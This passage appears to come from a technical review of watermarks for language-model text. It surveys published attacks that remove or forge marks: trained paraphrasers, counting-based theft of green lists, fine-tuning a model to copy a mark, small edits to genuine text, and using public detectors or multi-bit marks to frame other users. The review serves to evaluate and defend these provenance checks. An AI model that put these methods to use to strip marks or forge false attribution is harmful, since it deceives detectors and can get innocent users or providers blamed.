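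*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, the 2023 follow-up by KGW's designers, reported more hopeful results. Paraphrases tend to keep some word sequences from the original, and these still carry the mark. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or by purpose-built models, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens. When people rewrote marked text by hand, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to flag it at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

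These findings conflict less than they seem to. An AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can stay high even when detection at a strict threshold falls sharply. The studies also used texts of different lengths, and length strongly affects detection when a rewrite leaves only a small excess of green tokens. The table shows the arithmetic for γ = 0.5.

| Green share after rewriting | z at 200 tokens | z at 800 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
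|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.7 | 11.3 | 100 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 400 |
| 55% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1,600 |
| 52% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 10,000 |

Halving the excess of green tokens quadruples the length of text needed for detection. A single paraphrase may therefore leave the mark detectable in a long report but not in a short homework answer. Repeated paraphrasing can raise the required length beyond that of almost any real document.

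If rewriting leaves a stretch of text untouched, a detector can find the watermark more easily by scoring that stretch separately. Suppose a 1,000-token essay keeps 100 consecutive untouched tokens, 80% of them green, and the rest is at chance. The whole essay has a z-score of 1.9, but those 100 tokens alone have a z-score of 6. The follow-up study tested a detector that searches for the highest-scoring stretch. This detector needs a higher threshold because checking many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely.

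### Paraphrasers trained to remove marks

Most of the models in those tests are now old, and nobody had trained DIPPER to remove watermarks. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) trained paraphrasers to do this in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*. They assumed a remover who knows how the watermark works but not its key. The remover can mark text with other keys, have a small open model paraphrase it, and check which versions lose the mark and still read well. The remover then trains the model to favour those versions.

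The tuned paraphrasers evaded every watermark in the study, including KGW, more than 96% of the time with little loss of text quality. Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor. Paraphrasers trained against one watermark also worked on others, probably because all these watermarks depend on the exact choice of words. A designer therefore gains little by keeping the type of watermark secret. Testing with an off-the-shelf paraphraser also overstates how robust a watermark is.

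Some tests exaggerate an attack's success by ignoring the damage it does to the text. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on six families of watermark, using Llama and Qwen models. It counted a removal as successful only if the detector missed the watermark and an automatic judge accepted the text's quality. An attack called SIRA removed the most marks from web text. SIRA uses a second model to find the least predictable spans, which carry the most information, and rewrites only those.

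Once text quality counted towards success, SIRA did worse than the simplest method, asking a language model to rewrite the passage while keeping its meaning. Plain rewriting had the highest average success at all three levels of strictness that Li and colleagues tried, although its lead was narrowest against KGW and an unbiased watermark. SIRA probably fell behind because unpredictable words carry most of the mark and much of the content. A buyer should first ask how well a watermark survives plain rewriting, since this attack needs no special tool or stolen green list.

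### OpenAI's figures for its own mark

Editing tests of a mark in commercial use are rare, but OpenAI published some for textGrain in October 2026, all at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower in mathematics. The editing test used 400-token texts, according to 樊. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. It would presumably be lower for 200-token passages.

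A simple calculation gives a similar decline. At this threshold, a 92% detection rate corresponds to an average z of about 3.7. If the mark depended on the two preceding tokens and the edits fell at random, a token would keep its mark with probability 0.9³ after 10% replacement and 0.75³ after 25%, and the detector would catch about 65% and 22% of the texts. The match shows that modest editing is enough to cut detection sharply when the mark starts out weak, but it does not establish textGrain's real context width, because texts differ in how strongly they carry the mark. KGW at δ = 2 averaged a z of 8.4 on half as many tokens, though in the easier news test.

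A review of marking techniques from the European Commission (2026) lists resilience to editing as one of the properties it derives from the EU AI Act. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

### The case that every strong mark can be removed

All these results concern particular watermarks, and a better design might resist the same attacks. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), argues that no design can resist every efficient attack. It calls a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. The proof that strong watermarks are impossible rests on three premises:

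1. The remover can judge quality. Given a prompt and a response, some program can tell whether the response is still good enough.
2. The remover can make small changes. Some program can alter part of a response, and the result has a reasonable chance of being as good as before.
3. Enough of these changes make the text forget its start. If the remover keeps making random changes and rejects those that lower quality, the text wanders among the good responses to the prompt. After a feasible number of steps, where it ends up no longer depends on where it began.

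By the third premise, the final text depends on the prompt and on chance, no longer on the key that shaped the original. It is therefore like a good response from someone who never used the marked model. A detector that often flagged such texts would also often flag innocent writers, so any detector either misses the final text or has too many false positives to be useful.

The remover does not need the key or need to know what type of mark was used. For a green-red list, the walk can also be fairly short. If each accepted step replaces one random token in the earlier 200-token example, where 80% of the tokens are green, an average fraction of (1 − 1/200)ⁿ of the original tokens remains after n steps. The expected z drops below 4 after about 75 steps under KGW-1 and about 150 with a fixed list.

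Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text that Llama 2 7B had written under KGW, Unigram-Watermark and a third scheme. They used a T5 model to replace short spans and GPT-3.5 to judge whether each new version was as good as the last. The attack removed all three marks with only a small loss of quality, as rated by GPT-4. However, GPT-3.5 is stronger than Llama 2 7B, so the experiment does not show that an attacker with only weak models could remove the marks.

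Each premise is open to dispute. The first is plausible for a product description, but judging a medical answer takes medical knowledge. Small errors also add up over a long walk. If 1% of accepted changes introduce a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake after 200 accepted changes is 87%.

The second premise is weakest for text such as code and proofs, where most small changes introduce errors. But such text is also hard to mark because it allows few alternative tokens.

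As for the third, the good responses may fall into separate groups, with no way to get from one to another by small changes that keep the quality high. For example, small changes cannot turn an essay that blames a war on trade into one that blames it on a king's vanity while keeping the essay coherent at every step. A mark in the choice of argument might therefore survive the walk. KGW's mark does not gain this protection, because its signal lies in individual word choices, which a remover can replace while keeping the same argument.

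Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the premises of the random-walk attack in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. After hundreds of edits, every text still had recognisable traces of its original, so the result still depended on the starting text. The best automatic judges were right about an edit's effect on quality only 77% of the time. The walks removed the mark in 26% of cases, or 10% when human reviewers also had to accept the quality.

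This is good evidence that the random walk is a poor practical attack. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is conditional on its premises. It also doesn't show that green-red lists are safe, because Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers remove the mark in a single rewrite, without the walk.

### Removers who already have a good model

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed KGW for settings where public models are much weaker than the marked one. They argued that someone with an equally strong unmarked model has no reason to remove a mark, since that model can write the text. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), which concerns marks built into a model's weights, acknowledges a similar limit, that no mark can withstand someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model.

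Public models are no longer much weaker. By late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights were only about three months behind the best closed ones, which hardly matters for a school essay, a fake review or a propaganda post. The argument is correct for such text, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to detect it, because a determined writer can avoid the watermark by never using a marked model. The mark is then mainly useful for detecting people who copy a marked assistant's answer without much editing. Xiang Li described textGrain's practical use to 樊 in much the same terms.

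The argument fails where the marked model can do something the open one cannot, such as solve a hard technical problem. The open model can still remove the mark if it can explain the solution in other words and keep the facts straight, even if it could not have found the solution itself. Diaa and colleagues' results with small paraphrasers suggest that rewording takes far less ability than writing the original. Someone can therefore get the solution from the stronger model and have the weaker one reword it. Weak paraphrasers lose quality, as the T5 test showed, but a rewriter that is only three months behind the marked model should lose much less.

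## Testing whether the mark can be learned and forged

Forgery, also called spoofing, makes a detector flag text that the marked model never wrote. It can do more harm than removal because it creates false evidence. A forger could publish abusive text with a provider's mark and damage the provider's reputation. If the mark contains a user number, the forger could get an innocent customer accused. A mark that survives paraphrasing may still be easy to copy.

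### Stealing the green lists by counting

Green tokens appear more often in marked text than in ordinary text, and anyone who can query the marked model can count them. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) uses this difference in an automatic attack. It assumes the forger knows the scheme and its settings but not the key, cannot use the detector, and has an ordinary language model.

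The forger sends the marked model many prompts and counts how often each token follows each context. The forger then runs the same prompts through their own model to get the frequencies for ordinary text, and divides each token's frequency in the marked text by its frequency in the ordinary text. If the ratio is below 1, the token scores 0. Otherwise, its score is half the ratio, up to a maximum of 1. A score of 1 means the token is probably green.

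The tests used a strong mark, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. If green tokens would otherwise hold a quarter of the probability, it makes each green token about 3.8 times as likely and each red token about one-fourteenth as likely. A forger who has seen the context often enough can then easily tell the two groups apart.

Wide contexts make the mark difficult to learn. The attack collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens, or at most 24 million tokens. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, each single-token context would appear about 750 times on average. But there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible three-token contexts, so most never appear.

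For this reason, researchers had thought a variant called KGW2-SelfHash was safe. It hashes the three preceding tokens and the candidate token, and only the smallest of the four hashes, together with the candidate's own, determines the colour. If one preceding token usually has the smallest hash, the forger can pool all the passages where that token occurs nearby. The attack estimates which token this is and adds the pooled scores to those for the full context. Without the pooled scores, success fell from around 80% to below 50%, at a false-positive rate of 1 in a million.

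The forger's model adds a multiple of these scores to its own logits as it writes, while a paraphraser subtracts them to remove the mark. The table shows results for texts from Llama 2 7B on creative-writing prompts, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Forgeries counted only if GPT-4 rated their quality at least 6.5 out of 10, and removals only if the paraphrase kept the meaning.

| Scheme | Tokens that set the list | Forged | Removed by DIPPER | Removed by DIPPER with stolen scores |
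|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram-Watermark | None | 79% | 11% | 94% |
| KGW-1 | One preceding | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| KGW2-SelfHash | Three preceding and the candidate, smallest hash | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| KGW2-Sum | Three preceding, all combined | 54% | 79% | 98% |

Forgery succeeded in 89% of cases against the hard version of KGW, which bans red tokens. Across the main tests on KGW2-SelfHash, both forgery and removal succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and about 10,000 worked nearly as well. Success rates were no lower on harmful questions. Llama 2 13B refused all of these, but the forger's model, Mistral-7B, refused only 4%, so a forger can make text appear to come from a provider whose own model would have refused to write it.

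The results also show that a mark can pass removal tests based on ordinary paraphrasing and still fail against an attacker who has learned it. KGW2-SelfHash withstood ordinary paraphrasing of texts over 1,000 tokens long almost perfectly, but not paraphrasing with stolen scores. Designers had expected marks that are easy to learn to at least be hard to remove. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), a later study of stealing, found a similar weakness. Using 10,000 marked news texts from each of two models, it combined its own stealing method with DIPPER and, in several settings, reduced detection to 3% or less at a 1% false-positive rate.

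### Learning the mark by training

A forger can also skip the counting and train a model on marked text until it produces the mark itself. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on 640,000 marked samples from another. The table gives the median p-value of 200-token texts from the marked model and from the fine-tuned copy. Unmarked text has a median of 0.5. The KGW rows use δ = 2.

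| Scheme | Context width | Marked model | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| KGW | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KGW | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

The copy learned a fixed list almost perfectly and KGW-1 well, but it learned KGW with two tokens of context only very weakly. It learned Gumbel-max strongly with two tokens, weakly with three and barely with four. More training helps. In a related method that uses the marked model's probabilities, training five times longer lowered the median p-value for KGW with two tokens from 0.1 to 0.012.

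Gu and colleagues then tried to forge the mark by training Alpaca-7B on answers from a Llama 2 chat model marked with KGW-1. They asked both models harmful questions. The Llama model never gave a harmful answer, but the trained Alpaca model did 71% of the time. Its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens. That p-value is low enough to raise suspicion, but a detector with a threshold of z = 4 would miss most of these answers.

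DITTO, by An, Park and colleagues (2025), strengthens the copied mark. It compares a model's logits before and after training on marked text, averages the differences for each context, and adds an amplified version of these averages to the logits of the model that writes the forgery. The forger doesn't need to know which watermark the provider uses.

A provider can use the same leak to check whether someone trained a model on its marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Running the ordinary detector on the suspect model's output reveals little, because the model has learned green tokens only for contexts it saw in training. A better test feeds marked text through the model and counts how often the next token it predicts is green. The test counts each combination of context and token once and skips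 contexts that have already appeared in the input, where the model may be copying. When the researchers did not skip these contexts and tested models through their answers alone, models that had never seen marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of them marked with KGW using two tokens of context.

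| What the provider has | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights and the marked texts it was trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Only the model's answers and those texts | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The weights but not those texts | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Only the model's answers | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

Wide contexts weaken this test too. In a separate experiment, where all the training text was marked, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one token of context to 0.04 with four. A designer who widens the context to prevent forgery therefore loses much of the ability to detect unauthorised training. Fine-tuning the suspect model again on human text weakened the evidence but did not erase it; in one test the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies the method to benchmark questions to find out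 whether a model was trained on them.

### Changing a few words of genuine text

The easiest forgery requires only one marked text and no knowledge of the lists. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls it piggyback spoofing. The forger changes a few words of a genuine answer to make it false, and the remaining words still carry the mark. In one example, a marked biography of Alan Turing had a z-score of 5.98, and the score stayed the same after the text was edited to say he was an American born in 1950.

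The researchers had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each marked text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. About 94% of the edited texts still had a z-score above 4. Of 100 checked by hand, 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. This result is expected because a robust mark is meant to survive small edits. In the earlier 200-token example under KGW-1, replacing three separate tokens lowers the green count by at most six, so z falls from 8.5 to no lower than 7.6.

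No choice of context width solves this, because a detector that tolerates a user's harmless corrections also tolerates a forger's edits. Pang and colleagues suggest adding a digital signature, which would show, if valid, that nobody had changed the text. Any edit would invalidate the signature, so the lack of a valid one would prove nothing.

### Using several keys

A provider can make the mark harder to steal by switching between keys, which gives an attacker fewer samples from each one. But an attacker who can sample the next token after the same text under different keys can average out the keys' biases and recover nearly unmarked text. In an example from Pang and colleagues, this produced an answer with a z-score of only 2.4. A small set of keys also gives limited protection against forgery. When a marked model used one of four keys for each answer, Jovanović and colleagues still forged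 the mark in 68% to 73% of cases.

Switching keys at every token makes the watermark harder to detect. The detector has no record of which key was used, so it has to count a token as a hit if any key makes it green. With γ = 0.5 and five keys, an unmarked token is a hit with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Even if all 200 tokens of a marked text are hits, z is only 2.5, and a text made up entirely of hits would need about 500 tokens to reach 4. Using one key for each whole answer weakens detection much less. The detector runs five separate tests, one per key, and raising the threshold from 4 to about 4.4 keeps the overall false-positive rate the same.

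### Letting anyone check for the mark

If only the provider can run the detector, others have to trust the results it reports. But an open detector gives attackers feedback. They can forge the mark by trying different words and keeping those that raise the score, or remove it by keeping those that lower the score. Three proposals are meant to make open detection safer.

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses two neural networks. The provider keeps the one that writes the mark private and publishes the one that detects it. This prevents users from reading the green lists directly from the detector. Its security depends on the assumption that building the writing network from the detecting network is much harder than the reverse, which is a weaker basis than a cryptographic proof.

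*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) hides a digital signature in the text. The program redraws pieces of text until they encode the signature, and uses error correction to help with passages that allow little choice of words. Anyone can verify the signature with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can create one. This gives a provable guarantee against forging new signatures, as long as the private key stays secret. The scheme is weaker against removal, because detection needs an unbroken stretch of text to survive.

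The third proposal is to accept some risk and measure it. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested what attackers can learn from different kinds of detector. Attackers rephrased marked answers to remove a KGW mark, or rephrased human-written answers to forge one.

| What the detector reveals | Marks removed | Marks forged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 90.1% | 0.4% |
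| Yes or no | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| A score for each token | 100% | 78.6% |

Publishing an overall p-value is almost as risky as publishing token scores, because an attacker can change one token and see how the p-value changes. A yes-or-no answer gives little extra help to someone trying to remove a mark, since ordinary rephrasing already removes most marks, but it does help someone who has already stolen the lists to forge one. When Jovanović and colleagues wrote five forgeries for each prompt and used the detector to choose the best, their success rate rose to nearly 100%.

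Milis and colleagues split the mark between two keys. Each token uses one of them at random, and the provider publishes only one. In genuinely watermarked text, both keys should give similar scores. A forger guided by the public detector raises only the public score, so the provider can spot the imbalance.

This defence worked against careless forgers, but less well against those who tried to keep the imbalance small. In the worst case, forgeries made by editing words passed the public detector 99.9% of the time and both of the provider's private checks 44.7% of the time. These forgers could see token scores, which a provider does not have to publish. The defence also requires the provider to settle disputed cases, since a school or website with only the public detector cannot see the imbalance. Piggyback edits would probably evade the defence too, because they weaken both halves of the mark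 about equally.

### Pinning the mark on another user

A forger can also change the message in a multi-bit mark, as Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) showed in *Pin It on Anyone*. Without knowing the key, the forger rewrites a text so that the decoder attributes it to a chosen user instead of the forger.

In the two-list version of MPAC, each context points to a hidden position in the user number, and the bit there determines which half of the vocabulary is green. The attacker holds several accounts with known numbers and finds each account's green half by comparing its word probabilities with those of the unmarked model. Two accounts have the same green half when their numbers have the same bit at the hidden position. With enough accounts, the attacker can work out the position from which accounts match, then use the victim's bit at that position to choose which half to favour.

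The researchers tested this on 200-token texts from four models, using eight accounts for 8-bit numbers and twelve for 16-bit numbers. The decoder returned exactly the chosen number in 96% to 100% of cases. The rewrites lost some of the original content, scoring 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5 for faithfulness, against 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. That may not matter to someone who only wants a harmful text traced to another person. Four other multi-bit schemes also failed, though the number of accounts needed varied widely, and CycleShift needed only one.

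The attack requires the unmarked model, the full next-token probabilities for every account, and the user numbers hidden in those accounts' texts. For a closed model, these requirements mostly limit the threat to insiders. A provider can block the attack by hiding the numbers, withholding the probabilities or using different lists for each account. Even so, a decoded user number should not be the only evidence against someone.

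### Scoring a design by its weaker side

A design can look secure if a test covers only removal or only forgery. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, assume an attacker who reads the published design and chooses whichever attack works better. They ran up to three kinds of forger against each watermark and reported the best one's success at a 5% false-positive rate, so a score of 0.05 is no better than chance. For removal, they reported how much of the detector's advantage over guessing the most damaging edit destroyed. These are the results on OPT-1.3B:

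| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram-Watermark | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| KGW-1 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| SIR | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| KGW-4 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| DiPmark | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| KeyedLex | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The first three designs keep most of their signal under editing but are easy to forge, while the next three lose most of it but resist forgery. A forger can learn SIR's lists by grouping passages with similar meanings and counting the favoured words in each group, even though the lists depend on meaning, which was supposed to make them hard to learn.

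KGW-4's score may overstate how well it resists forgery. The forger in that test counted words in only 200 texts, whereas the forger in the 2024 stealing study had 30,000 answers and forged KGW2-Sum, which uses three tokens of context, 54% of the time. Carmona and colleagues ran stronger forgers on SynthID-Text and DiPmark, using 5,000 to 12,000 texts, and both marks resisted them. But both marks preserve the distribution and read several preceding tokens, so the test does not show which feature protects them.

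KeyedLex, the researchers' own design, picks one of four green lists for each sentence. The choice depends on the grammar of the previous sentence, measured by its share of nouns, verbs and other word classes. "The nurse opened the door" and "The pilot missed the train" have the same mix, so the sentence after either one uses the same list. The detector tries all four lists on each sentence and uses the previous sentence's grammar only as a hint, so rewording one sentence does not hide the mark in the next.

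Judged by the worse of its forgery and removal scores, KeyedLex does best on OPT-1.3B, but it is a compromise. Removing punctuation destroys about half its signal because the detector can no longer separate the sentences. Even without an attack, the detector caught only 87.5% of its marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 99% for KGW-1. A forger who was given the true lists succeeded only 56% of the time, so the low forgery score partly reflects how hard the mark is to write rather than how well the lists stay secret. On Mistral-7B, the scores were worse, at 0.56 for forgery and 0.60 for removal.

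Scoring by the weaker side also treats the two failures as equally serious. A provider more worried about false accusations than missed texts would still do better with SynthID-Text. The comparison used only English text from two small models. It tested the public version of SynthID-Text because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public.
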